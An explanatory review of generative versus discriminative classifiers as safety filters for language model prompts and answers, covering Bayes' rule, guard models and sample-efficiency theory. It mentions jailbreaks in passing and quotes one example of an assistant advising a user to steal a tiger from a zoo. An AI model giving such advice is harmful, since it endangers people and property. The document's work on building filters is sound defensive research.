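# Generative versus discriminative classifiers as safety filters for language models

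## Two ways to build a filter for harmful text

A safety filter is a classifier that checks the prompts to a language model, the model's answers, or both for harmful content. Companies that run chatbots add these filters because the model's training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that training. The filter labels each text as harmful or harmless and normally also gives a probability that it is harmful. The operator picks a threshold and blocks any text whose probability is above it.

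That probability can come from two kinds of model. A discriminative classifier is trained directly to output P(label | text), the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier contains one model of harmful text and one of harmless text. It computes the text's probability under each, then uses Bayes' rule to convert the comparison into a probability of harm. This distinction is old in statistics. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) restates it in the terms of the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan, in which a generative classifier learns the joint distribution of inputs and labels, while a discriminative classifier leaves the distribution of the inputs unspecified. Nearly all safety filters now in use are discriminative.

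### Before the model, after it, or during

A filter can check the prompts sent to a language model, the model's responses, or both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes Meta's filter of the same name, treats these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them. In the paper's example, a user safely asks how to buy a tiger in America, but the assistant gives an unsafe answer, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo.

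When a model refuses a malicious request, the prompt is harmful but the exchange is not. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) therefore labels each prompt and each exchange separately, and the exchange's label depends on whether the answer complies with a malicious intent. The same prompt can lead to a harmful exchange with one model and a harmless one with another, and a filter in front of the model cannot detect that difference. It can, however, reject the prompt before the model does any computation on it, which is called prompt gating.

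Most guards need the complete answer, so a user may read harmful text before the verdict arrives. Others check the text while the model is still writing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "Stream" version that gives a verdict at every token (a word or piece of a word) and is modestly less accurate than the version that judges whole texts.

### Bayes' rule applied to text

The generative approach starts from a small story about how text comes to exist. In the version of *Gen-Z* (2023), an author first decides to write a negative review and then writes it. The label comes first and the text follows from it. Classification runs the story backwards, and Bayes' rule gives the way back:

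P(harmful | text) = P(text | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(text)

The same equation holds for "harmless". Dividing one by the other removes P(text), which is the same in both, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log P(text | harmful) − log P(text | harmless)

Given a text, the log-odds of harm are the logarithm of P(harmful) / P(harmless). The prior is the share of texts that the operator assumes are harmful before reading any. Subtracting the prior's log-odds from the log-odds of harm leaves the log-likelihood ratio, which is the evidence that the text itself adds.

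A language model can supply the two likelihoods, since its basic operation is to give a probability for the next token. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, replace the marker that normally opens a sequence with a token for the class. They train the model on the whole sequence, which makes it a class-conditional language model: it gives the probability of a text on the assumption that the text belongs to the stated class. The log-probability of a text is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the rule becomes:

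posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum over all tokens of ( log P(token | earlier tokens, harmful) − log P(token | earlier tokens, harmless) )

Naive Bayes, the oldest text classifier of this kind, simplifies the sum by ignoring the earlier tokens.

If 1 prompt in 100 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the prior log-odds are −4.6. Take the prompt "How do I get into my neighbour's account", with invented figures for the token terms. "How do I" adds 0.2, "get into" adds 0.9, "my" subtracts 0.3, "neighbour's" adds 2.4 and "account" adds 2.8. A term of 2.4 means that the harmful-text model gives the word about eleven times the probability at that point that the harmless-text model does. The terms sum to +6.0, so the posterior log-odds are 1.4 and the probability of harm is about 0.80.

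If the last word were "band", with a term of −3.5, the sum would fall to −0.3 and the probability to less than 1 percent. The probability depends just as much on the prior. The original prompt, with its sum of +6.0, would have a probability of 0.998 if half of all prompts were harmful, and 0.29 if 1 in 1,000 were.

To classify an answer, the filter takes the prompt as given and compares P(answer | prompt, harmful) with P(answer | prompt, harmless). Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a generative filter called LLaDA-Guard this way. They also point out that the likelihood ratio is appealing in theory. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more harmful texts at the same rate of false alarms if the two likelihoods are exact. Real language models only approximate these likelihoods, so the lemma doesn't guarantee anything about a particular filter.

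### The direct route

A discriminative classifier can arrive at the same 0.80 with no probability for any word of the prompt. In the standard design, which Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, use as their discriminative baseline, a neural network called an encoder turns the whole text into one list of numbers, h. A final layer of weights, W, turns h into one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

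P(label | text) = softmax(W h)

If the harmful label scores 0.9 and the harmless label −0.5, the difference is 1.4, which again gives a probability of 0.80 that the text is harmful. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. The classifier can use any property of the text that separates the two classes, and once it predicts the labels correctly, the loss does not require it to account for the rest of the text.

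Sometimes the feature that separates the classes is outside the text being judged. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a filter for answers, describes a training set in which only 3,122 of 144,721 unsafe answers (2.2 percent) contain any safe text before the harm begins. On such data, a filter can do well by using the prompt and ignoring the answer.

Lek and colleagues measured this failure in finished guards. They built 250 matched pairs, each with the same safe answer attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and had each guard classify the answer. The unsafe prompt raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, both discriminative, but by only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Not all discriminative guards fail this way. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard use separate templates for prompts and answers, and their verdicts moved by less than one point.

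The prior is also harder to find in a discriminative classifier. A generative classifier has a separate term for it, which the operator can change by changing one number. In a discriminative classifier, the mix of labels in the training data takes the place of that term. Slightly under half of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues collected for Llama Guard were unsafe, compared with 1 in 100 in the example above. When the Qwen developers doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, their model began to pass borderline texts that it had flagged before.

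### Why a guard that writes "unsafe" is still discriminative

Most current filters are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned or prompted to output a safety verdict. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", then lists the categories of harm, and its score is the probability of that first word. Because such a model writes its verdict, people often call it generative. The main Qwen guard has the word in its name, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) applies it to all the guards descended from Llama Guard.

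The name "generative" is wrong in the sense of Bayes' rule, as Na's training recipe shows. The loss excludes the prompt tokens, so the model learns only to produce the right output after reading the text. That is P(label | text), with a word as the label. The same is true of guards that write out their reasoning first, since the reasoning is also conditional on the text. The underlying language model learned to predict text in its original training, but it never learned separate distributions for harmful and harmless text.

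This confusion can lead readers to misinterpret results. Na compares "generative" guards with a "discriminative" encoder of 395 million parameters and finds that the encoder performs as well or slightly better. Its average F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught, is 82.90, against 82.05 for GuardReasoner-1B, a guard that writes out its reasoning. This is decent evidence that a filter can work without writing anything, but it doesn't test filters that use Bayes' rule, because both models learn P(label | text).

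### The position of the label

A more reliable test than the name is to check which tokens the training loss counts and where the label stands among them. The joint probability of a text and its label splits in two ways:

log P(text, label) = log P(label) + log P(text | label)

log P(text, label) = log P(text) + log P(label | text)

A model that reads from left to right learns the probability of the text given the label if the label comes first, and the probability of the label given the text if the label comes last. Perfect models of either kind would give identical classifications. Trained models only approximate these probabilities, so their classifications can differ depending on the order.

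Kasa and colleagues call a model of the second type pseudo-generative. It learns to predict the text and the label together, but log P(text) is the same for every label, so the choice of label depends only on P(label | text), as in a discriminative classifier. Learning to predict the text can still help, but only through the weights that the two tasks share.

| Classifier | Order in training | What the loss counts | Quantity that decides | Passes per text, two labels |
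|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | text, then label | label | P(label given text) | 1 |
| Pseudo-generative | text, then label | text and label | P(label given text) | 1 |
| Generative | label, then text | text | P(text given label) | 2 |

The last column shows a practical drawback of the generative design, since the model must process the text once under each label. Another drawback is that the generative score is a sum over every token, so small rounding errors can add up as the text gets longer. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained classifiers of all three types on sentiment, news-topic and emotion data and then ran them with less precise arithmetic. About 1 percent of the generative classifier's labels changed, and none of the discriminative classifier's did.

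In models that read in both directions and learn by filling in hidden tokens, whether a classifier is generative or discriminative depends on what the model fills in, not on where the label appears. LLaDA-Guard, a model of this type, hides some tokens of the prompt or answer and measures their log-probability, first with the label "unsafe" and then with the label "safe". The difference between the two estimates the log-likelihood ratio. If the label is hidden and the text is shown, the same model acts as an ordinary discriminative classifier.

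Lek and colleagues compared these two uses of the same weights on five safety benchmarks. Scoring the text beat predicting the label by about 4 points of F1 on average, with gains of around 8 points on the two sets of answers and less than 2 on the three sets of prompts. The comparison probably favors the generative approach, because the fine-tuning had prepared the weights for restoring text, not predicting the label. LLaDA-Guard is also partly discriminative, since one part of its loss trains it to separate the two labels, while the other trains it to make the text probable under the correct label.

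### How to measure a filter

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts that a filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the filter's threshold raises both rates. Na notes that operators usually fix a small false-positive rate and then measure the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate has to be small because, when harmful prompts are rare, even a low rate can block many harmless ones. For example, if 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a filter with a true-positive rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent catches 90 harmful prompts and blocks 99 harmless ones.

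Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated filter gives texts a 0.80 probability of being harmful, about 80 percent of them are. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with zero being perfect. Good calibration alone does not make a filter useful. If 1 text in 100 is harmful, a filter that gives every text a probability of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but catches nothing.

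In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data. It can hide a dependence on spurious features, which are properties that correlate with the label in the training data but don't define it. Li and colleagues give the example of recognising blond hair in photographs of faces. The training data contain very few blond men, so models tend to treat being a man as a sign of not being blond. A classifier with standard training reached 92.4 percent in-distribution accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 50.5 percent. For a toxicity filter, a group might be the harmless comments that mention a particular religion.

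Rare groups are one form of distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it classifies in use. Another is a change of source, as when Li and colleagues trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth. The same problem arises for a safety filter when users adopt new slang or a new style of jailbreak.

Most controlled comparisons of the two kinds of classifier use reviews, news, online comments or images, and few use prompts to language models. Four questions matter most for a safety filter. The first is how many labelled examples each approach needs, since the generative classifier has to model whole texts but also learns from every token. The second is whether an operator can trust the probabilities. The generative classifier sums many imperfect per-token log-probabilities, and the discriminative one takes its prior from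 the share of harmful texts in its training data. The third is whether modelling the whole text helps a filter handle unfamiliar material, or whether unfamiliar wording distorts the likelihoods. The fourth is which approach is harder to evade deliberately.

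## Naive Bayes and logistic regression: the theory of which needs less data

Most of the theory about how much data the two approaches need concerns two small classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Both reduce a text to a list of features, such as whether each word of a vocabulary occurs in it. Naive Bayes, the generative classifier, estimates how common each word is in harmful and in harmless texts, assuming that words occur independently within each class. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, gives each word a weight and adjusts the weights until their sum predicts the label as well as possible. Both can learn the same kind of rule, so comparing them isolates the effect of the learning method.

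### The same rule, learned in two ways

Suppose a training set has 200 harmful prompts and 800 harmless ones, and the word "untraceable" occurs in 18 of the harmful prompts and 4 of the harmless ones. Naive Bayes uses these counts to estimate the word's probability in each class, usually after adding 1 to each count and 2 to each total. This smoothing prevents a word that is missing from one class from getting a probability of zero there. The estimates are 19/202, or 9.4 percent, for harmful prompts and 5/802, or 0.6 percent, for harmless ones. Their ratio is about 15, and the word's presence adds the logarithm of that ratio, 2.7, to the log-odds of harm. Its absence subtracts 0.09. Other words in the vocabulary do not affect these numbers.

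Adding up the contributions of all n words gives a linear rule:

log-odds of harm = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the word's weight, and b is a constant that includes the prior. UW-Madison's lecture slides *Discriminative vs. Generative Learning* derive this form from Bayes' rule and show that logistic regression has the same form. In naive Bayes, the weights are log ratios of word probabilities, which are estimated directly from word counts. Logistic regression instead adjusts its weights in steps. At each step, the change to the weight of "untraceable" depends on the current prediction errors for the prompts that contain the word, and those predictions also depend on the weights of the other words in those prompts.

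Logistic regression's joint search for weights helps when words carry the same evidence. Suppose "pipe" and "bomb" only ever occur together, and the pair is ten times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones. The pair should add log 10, or 2.3, to the log-odds of harm, but naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and adds 4.6. If 1 prompt in 100 is harmful and the other words are neutral, naive Bayes gives a probability of harm of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.09. Logistic regression can give each word a weight of 1.15, for the correct total of 2.3. The UW-Madison slides use redundant features like these to explain why logistic regression should do better when training data is plentiful. If the words are independent within each class, the two methods converge to the same classifier as training data grows.

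### Efron's comparison, with a correct model of the classes

The first careful comparison used a different generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian (a multivariate bell curve). The classes have different means but share a covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. This model also gives a linear rule, but it doesn't require the features to be independent.

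In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with discriminant analysis when this Gaussian model is exactly right. He measured each method's excess error, which is its error above the minimum that even a perfect classifier makes when the classes overlap. Lee and Wang reproduce his figures for two classes of equal size in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*. An efficiency of 0.5 means that with a large training set logistic regression has twice the excess error of discriminant analysis. The excess error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, so logistic regression also needs twice as many examples to do equally well. The last column below is the reciprocal of the efficiency.

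| Distance between class means (in standard deviations) | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed, relative to discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 times |
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 times |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 0.786 | 1.27 times |
| 3.0 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 times |
| 3.5 | 4.0% | 0.486 | 2.06 times |
| 4.0 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 times |

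Efron concluded that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as effective as discriminant analysis. The gap is widest when the classes are easy to tell apart. Logistic regression learns little from examples it already classifies with near certainty, and almost all examples are like that when the classes are far apart. Discriminant analysis still uses every example to estimate the means and the covariance.

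These results describe the limit of large training sets, but Lee and Wang found the same ordering in simulations with five features and as few as 50 examples. They also give Efron's figures for unequal classes, which are closer to a safety filter's situation. When 90% of examples come from one class and the distance is 3.0, the efficiency is 0.667 with one feature and approaches 0.511 as features are added. For equal classes at the same distance, it is 0.641.

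This is the best case for the generative approach, because the data come from the model that discriminant analysis assumes. Even here, it reduces the data needed by only a constant factor, rarely more than three. Labelling errors shrink this advantage. *The effect of errors in diagnosis and measurement on the estimation* found that logistic regression compares better with discriminant analysis when the data contain errors than when they don't. Labels for harmful text do contain errors, since annotators often disagree about borderline cases.

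Discriminant analysis also has a problem with text because the covariance matrix is so large. With 1,000 features, it has 500,500 separate entries. The classifier needs the inverse of this matrix, but *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes that the estimated matrix becomes unstable or impossible to invert when the number of features approaches or exceeds the number of examples.

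### Order log n against order n

Naive Bayes avoids the problem by leaving out the covariances. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), Ng and Jordan argued that the standard case for discriminative classifiers was only partly right. Most machine learning researchers at the time thought these classifiers were almost always preferable. The best-known reason came from the theorist Vladimir Vapnik, who held that one should not solve a harder problem (modelling the text) on the way to an easier one (choosing the label).

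The asymptotic error of logistic regression is provably no higher than that of naive Bayes, if logistic regression is treated as a method that directly minimises the number of classification mistakes. With unlimited data, such a method finds the best linear rule, and naive Bayes also finds a linear rule, which cannot be better. In practice, people minimise the logistic loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to optimise, and the rule that minimises it does not always make the fewest mistakes.

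They also show that logistic regression needs on the order of n training examples to come close to its asymptotic error, where n is the number of features. Naive Bayes can come close to its own asymptotic error, which may be higher, with on the order of log n examples.

The logarithm comes from the fact that naive Bayes estimates each parameter separately. Take a class with m examples. By a standard inequality, the chance that the estimated frequency of one word is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m), which falls exponentially as m grows. Two classes and n words make 2n such estimates. The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, here 4n·exp(−2ε²m). Setting this to 5 percent and solving for m gives:

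m = log(80n) / (2ε²)

To get all the frequencies within 5 percentage points, the formula gives a requirement of about 2,260 examples per class with 1,000 words and about 3,040 with 50,000 words. The requirement grows by only a third when the number of words grows 50-fold. This is less than the growth in log n, which is about 1.6-fold, because of the constant inside the logarithm. A requirement on the order of n would grow 50-fold.

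Naive Bayes can mislabel a text even when its estimated frequencies are accurate, because the score is a sum of n terms. If each term is slightly off, the sum can be off by n times as much, and if the true score is close enough to zero, this error changes its sign. Ng and Jordan therefore need the scores to lie far from zero, at a distance that grows with n. They show this happens if a fixed share of the features differ between the classes by at least a fixed amount, and if the features are independent within each class or at least not so strongly correlated that the score varies wildly. They also assume that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data and that no feature has a probability too close to 0 or 1.

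Words satisfy these conditions poorly. Most words in a large vocabulary have nothing to do with harm, so the share that helps tends to shrink as the vocabulary grows. Most words are also rare, and for a word found in 1 prompt in 10,000, an estimate within 5 percentage points is useless. Suppose a word occurs once in the training set above, in a harmless prompt. With smoothing, its estimated frequency is 1/202 in harmful prompts and 2/802 in harmless ones, so naive Bayes treats it as evidence of harm and adds 0.7 to the log-odds, only because the harmful class has fewer examples. A filter trained on a handful of harmful prompts with a large vocabulary would have thousands of weights like this.

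Order log n examples are enough for naive Bayes under the conditions above, whereas order n examples are enough for logistic regression on any data. Some datasets do require that many, but on a particular dataset logistic regression may need far fewer. Practitioners also use regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which often improves logistic regression when data is scarce. Ng and Jordan mention regularisation but leave it out of their analysis on the grounds that it changes the family of models.

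### Fifteen small datasets

If naive Bayes needs fewer examples than logistic regression to level off, but levels off at a higher error, it should do better up to some training set size and logistic regression should do better beyond it. Ng and Jordan call this pattern "two regimes".

They looked for it in 15 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Eight had continuous features, such as the measurements in a diabetes study, and seven had discrete ones, such as the votes of members of the US Congress. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. They report that the results fit the theory surprisingly well. In the few cases where logistic regression did not catch up, they say the dataset was probably too small to show it. By a later count, there were six such cases, two with continuous features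 and four with discrete ones.

None of these datasets consists of running text, and the largest has only about 60 features, so they can't test the growth rates at the scale of a vocabulary. The method also put logistic regression at a disadvantage. When a training set is small, many linear rules often separate it perfectly, and in those cases Ng and Jordan reported the average error of rules picked at random. Li and colleagues note that on separable data, logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges to the rule with the widest margin between the classes, which usually generalises better than an arbitrary one. The early lead of naive Bayes in these experiments may therefore be somewhat larger than a practitioner would see.

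### Is it the generative approach or the independence assumption?

Ng and Jordan compared a generative classifier that assumes independence with a discriminative one that doesn't. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, objected that this comparison confounds two differences. If naive Bayes learns faster, it could be because it models the features or because it ignores their correlations and so has fewer parameters to estimate. Discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix can help separate these explanations, because it is also generative and gives a linear rule but accounts for correlations.

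They repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets, again with 1,000 splits, and added the full-covariance version for the eight continuous ones. The two regimes appeared in all eight continuous datasets with a diagonal covariance matrix, which is naive Bayes for Gaussian features, and in six of the eight with a full matrix. The exceptions were the diabetes data and a set of handwritten digits where the task was to tell 2 from 3. On the discrete datasets, where they compared ordinary naive Bayes with logistic regression, the two regimes appeared in only three of seven.

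The shape of the curves is more informative than the counts. On small training sets, full-covariance discriminant analysis beat logistic regression but lost to the diagonal version. On large ones, it roughly matched logistic regression and beat the diagonal version. This suggests that, on these datasets, most of the long-run disadvantage of naive Bayes came from the independence assumption, while its early advantage came partly from that assumption and partly from modelling the features at all.

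*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) had already shown that falsely assuming independent features can be useful. When the number of features grows faster than the number of examples, naive Bayes greatly outperforms full discriminant analysis under broad conditions, even though the features are correlated. The full version's error can approach 50 percent, the same as guessing, because its covariance estimates are too noisy. Which method does better can also depend on training set size when the two are not a generative–discriminative pair. Xue and Titterington cite a comparison in which logistic regression did better than decision trees on small training sets and worse on large ones. Logistic regression, the simpler method, learned quickly and then stopped improving. Part of the apparent advantage of generative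 methods therefore probably comes from having strong built-in assumptions, which other methods can have too.

Xue and Titterington also simulated 16 datasets with two features each, so they knew exactly how the classes were distributed. When the data fitted the assumptions of a version of discriminant analysis, that version was the best or tied for best at every training-set size. When the data broke the assumptions badly, as with the skewed, heavy-tailed log-normal distribution, logistic regression generally did better, and the generative classifiers showed no convincing lead at small training-set sizes. The two regimes seem to occur in the cases in between, where the generative model is wrong but still useful. With only two features, these simulations cannot test the log n versus n comparison, but they show that the generative and discriminative error curves do not always cross.

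They conclude that no general rule exists for choosing between the approaches, and that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in the model of P(text, label) or in the model of P(label | text). This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it isn't very helpful for making the choice, because in their own tests the generative classifiers often did better on small training sets even though nearly all the continuous features failed a check for Gaussian shape.

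### What a wrong model of the text costs

Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, proved a theorem about the dependence on the model for exponential families, a large group of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the word model of naive Bayes. They measured log-loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the true label a low probability. They split the total error into approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data, and estimation error, which is the extra error from a finite sample.

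If the model is correct, both approaches have zero approximation error, and the generative approach has an estimation error that is no higher and usually lower. In the smallest example, with one yes/no feature and one yes/no label, the generative estimation error is three quarters of the discriminative one. If the model is wrong, the discriminative approach has both lower approximation error and lower estimation error. Its estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, while the generative estimation error in general shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Increasing m from 100 to 10,000 therefore divides the discriminative estimation error by 100 and the generative one by 10.

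The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity, where even a tiny flaw in the model eventually dominates. Liang and Jordan therefore warn against taking it as proof that discriminative filters always win, even though every tractable model of text is wrong. They would still expect the generative approach to do better with a nearly correct model and a moderate number of examples. The theorem gives no threshold for "nearly correct" or "moderate".

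A generative classifier that assumes the wrong distribution can also be poorly calibrated even when its accuracy is only slightly worse. In *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, Lakkapragada (2026) simulated data from four non-Gaussian distributions and trained several classifiers on 1,000 examples. On exponentially distributed data, a generative classifier with the correct distribution reached 69.2 percent accuracy, and one that wrongly assumed Gaussians, each with its own variance, reached 67.7 percent. The expected calibration error was 2.4 percent for the correct model and 12.2 percent for the wrong one. In a related test on another distribution, the calibration gap between the correct model and the wrong ones persisted with 10,000 examples, because more data only makes a wrong model's estimates more precise.

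Logistic regression can also be misspecified, because it assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the features, even though it does not model the features themselves. That assumption holds for the exponential data, where logistic regression had a calibration error of 2.5 percent, about the same as the correct generative model. It fails for the data from the Weibull distribution, where the log-odds depend on the cube of the feature. There, logistic regression had a calibration error of 4.1 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the correct generative model, although both were 87.2 percent accurate. Naive Bayes has a similar problem on text, where it double-counts evidence and so tends to give probabilities that are too extreme.

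Combining the methods can limit the damage. The hybrid in *Discriminative classification with generative features* starts from the per-feature ratios of naive Bayes and then fits their combination discriminatively. For "pipe" and "bomb", this fit can keep both ratios but give each half the weight.

### Many classes and pretrained features

Few people would now build a filter on word counts. A more common design that needs little compute leaves a large pretrained network's weights unchanged and trains a small linear classifier, almost always logistic regression, on the numbers the network computes for each input. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked whether naive Bayes would need fewer labelled examples than logistic regression when trained on those numbers.

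Zheng and colleagues first extended Ng and Jordan's result from two classes to any fixed number of classes. They also replaced the idealised logistic regression, which minimises mistakes, with the real one, which minimises the logistic loss. This needed a new inequality to show that a classifier close to the lowest possible logistic loss is also close to the lowest possible error rate. The inequality requires the best linear rule to be nearly as good, in logistic loss, as the best rule of any shape. That is plausible for features from a good pretrained network, since such networks tend to make the classes almost linearly separable. Under this condition and others similar to Ng and Jordan's, order log n examples are again enough for naive Bayes, and order n for logistic regression.

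In the experiments, they used seven pretrained vision networks and two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. They modelled each feature as a Gaussian with the same variance in every class, which keeps the rule linear and the comparison fair. They tuned the regularisation of logistic regression on the full training data, which makes it a stronger baseline than in the 2001 experiments. They varied the number of training images, drawing five samples of each size.

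Naive Bayes approached its own asymptotic error faster in all 14 combinations of network and dataset, which clearly confirms the theory. But a classifier can settle quickly at a bad error rate, so accuracy matters more to a practitioner. The two regimes, in which naive Bayes is more accurate on small training sets, appeared in 8 of the 14 combinations. They appeared in all six where the network had learned from images with labels or captions, but in only two of the eight where it had learned from images alone.

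Zheng and colleagues suggest that training with labels or captions produces features that vary more within each class and differ more between classes, both of which, in theory, help naive Bayes learn from less data. Their measurements support this explanation only in part, so it is still a guess, although the pattern in the results is fairly clear. The two networks with the largest within-class variance, by their measure, had learned from images alone, and one of the networks trained with labels, a vision transformer, had one of the smallest separations between classes.

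This experiment is the closest in this line of work to a safety filter, though it still differs in important ways. Its features come from a pretrained network, as they would in a filter that uses a language model's internal activations. They are also dense, with a value for every input, which avoids the problem of rare words. But the inputs are photographs of subjects such as frogs and trucks, with equal numbers in each class, and none were chosen to fool the classifier.

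### A new harm with fifty examples

Suppose a new kind of fraud request appears, and the operator of a filter has 50 labelled prompts of that kind and many thousands of harmless ones. A pretrained language model represents each prompt as 1,000 numerical features. With only 50 positive examples, many linear rules will fit the training data perfectly, so the one logistic regression learns will depend heavily on the regularisation. Gaussian naive Bayes needs only the mean of each feature over the 50 prompts, plus variances that it can estimate almost entirely from the harmless ones. If another harm appears the next month, the operator can add another set of means without changing the old ones.

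The theory gives a decent reason to try naive Bayes here and to expect logistic regression to catch up as labels accumulate. It can't be used to predict how many labels that will take, because the bounds hold only up to constants that depend on the data. In 6 of the 14 image experiments, naive Bayes had no early lead. The relevant count is also the number of harmful examples rather than the total number of labels. If an operator labelled prompts at random and 1 in 1,000 was of the new kind, finding 50 examples would require about 50,000 labels for either classifier.

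All of these theorems also assume that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the texts the filter will classify. Fifty prompts from one online forum, or from a few testers who share a style, violate that assumption. Naive Bayes would quickly converge to a description of the forum, and logistic regression would have the same problem. More prompts from the same source may not help at all, so neither log n nor n describes how many more are needed.

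The results also do not carry over to a filter made of class-conditional language models. Such a model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so it does not assume independence, and the filter's decision rule is not linear in any fixed list of features. Kasa and colleagues likewise note that Ng and Jordan's analysis depends heavily on linearity and independence, and they treat how the two approaches compare for neural text classifiers as a question for experiment.

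For a particular filter, the UW-Madison slides also recommend training both classifiers and comparing them. With so few examples, the comparison is imprecise. If the operator held back all 50 harmful prompts for testing and a classifier caught 40 of them, the standard error of its true-positive rate would be almost 6 percentage points. Averaging over many random splits, as Ng and Jordan did, removes the chance variation from the split, but the result still depends on which 50 prompts happened to turn up. A difference of a few points would therefore be very weak evidence that one classifier is better.

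## Recurrent and transformer text classifiers as training data grows

Ng and Jordan's theory of the two regimes does not cover neural language models, which do not assume that words are independent. Researchers have therefore had to test whether generative classifiers still do better than discriminative ones on small training sets and worse on large ones.

### Recurrent networks in 2017

Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, as both generative and discriminative classifiers. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and, after each word, updates a summary stored as a list of numbers. The discriminative version averages these summaries and computes a score for each label from the average. The generative version predicts the next word from the current summary and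 a list of numbers that represents the label.

The six datasets contained news articles, Yelp reviews, encyclopedia entries and questions from Yahoo users, with between 115,000 and 1.4 million training examples each. When trained on all the data, the discriminative LSTM was 1.5 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate on every dataset than a generative version that shares most of its weights between labels. When trained on 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the generative version was more accurate in almost all cases on five of the six datasets. The exception was AG News, a set of short news articles on four topics.

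The full-data results also help explain why naive Bayes loses as training data grows. In Xue and Titterington's experiments on small tables of measurements, most of its disadvantage seemed to come from the independence assumption. Dropping that assumption helped much less on these texts. The generative LSTM beat naive Bayes on five of the six datasets but closed only about a quarter of the average gap between naive Bayes and the discriminative LSTM. A likely reason is that predicting every word is much harder than choosing a label, and a small network uses most of its capacity on words unrelated to the label.

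Yogatama and colleagues also introduced the classes one at a time, without letting the models go back to earlier examples. The discriminative LSTM learned to give every text the newest label, so its accuracy on the ten Yahoo topics fell to 10.0 percent. A generative classifier with a separate network for each topic reached 70.5 percent, the same as with ordinary training, because adding a network leaves the others unchanged.

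An operator could add a new category of harm to a filter in the same way. But an operator who has kept the old examples can retrain a discriminative filter on the old and new examples together, and that may well take less time. On the smallest dataset, the generative models took about two hours to train and the discriminative model took about 20 minutes. On the largest, the generative models took two days and the discriminative model took six hours.

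### Five ways to train a transformer

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language processing. A transformer passes the tokens of a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads update the representation of each token using those of other tokens. The most thorough comparison of generative and discriminative transformer classifiers is the 2025 paper by Kasa and colleagues, which won an Outstanding Paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

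The experiments used nine datasets. Four consist of movie reviews, and the others cover news topics, emotions, general sentiment, financial tweets, and hate speech and offensive language. The training sets had 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 examples, or all the available data. The models had one layer with one attention head, six layers with six heads, or twelve layers with twelve heads. Testing five methods with three random seeds on every combination of dataset, training set size and model size took 2,835 runs. All the models were trained from random weights, without pretraining.

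The five methods were:

- Encoder: the standard discriminative classifier, which learns only from the labels.
- Autoregressive, label first: a class-conditional language model, which predicts the text token by token after the label. It is the only one of the five that classifies through P(text | label).
- Autoregressive, label last: the pseudo-generative version of the same network, with the label after the text.
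- Masked: the network sees the text followed by "The label is" and the label, with 15 percent of the tokens hidden, and learns to fill them in from the context on both sides. To classify, it fills in a hidden label.
- Discrete diffusion: training hides anything from a few tokens to all of them, and the network learns to restore the original. It also classifies by filling in a hidden label.

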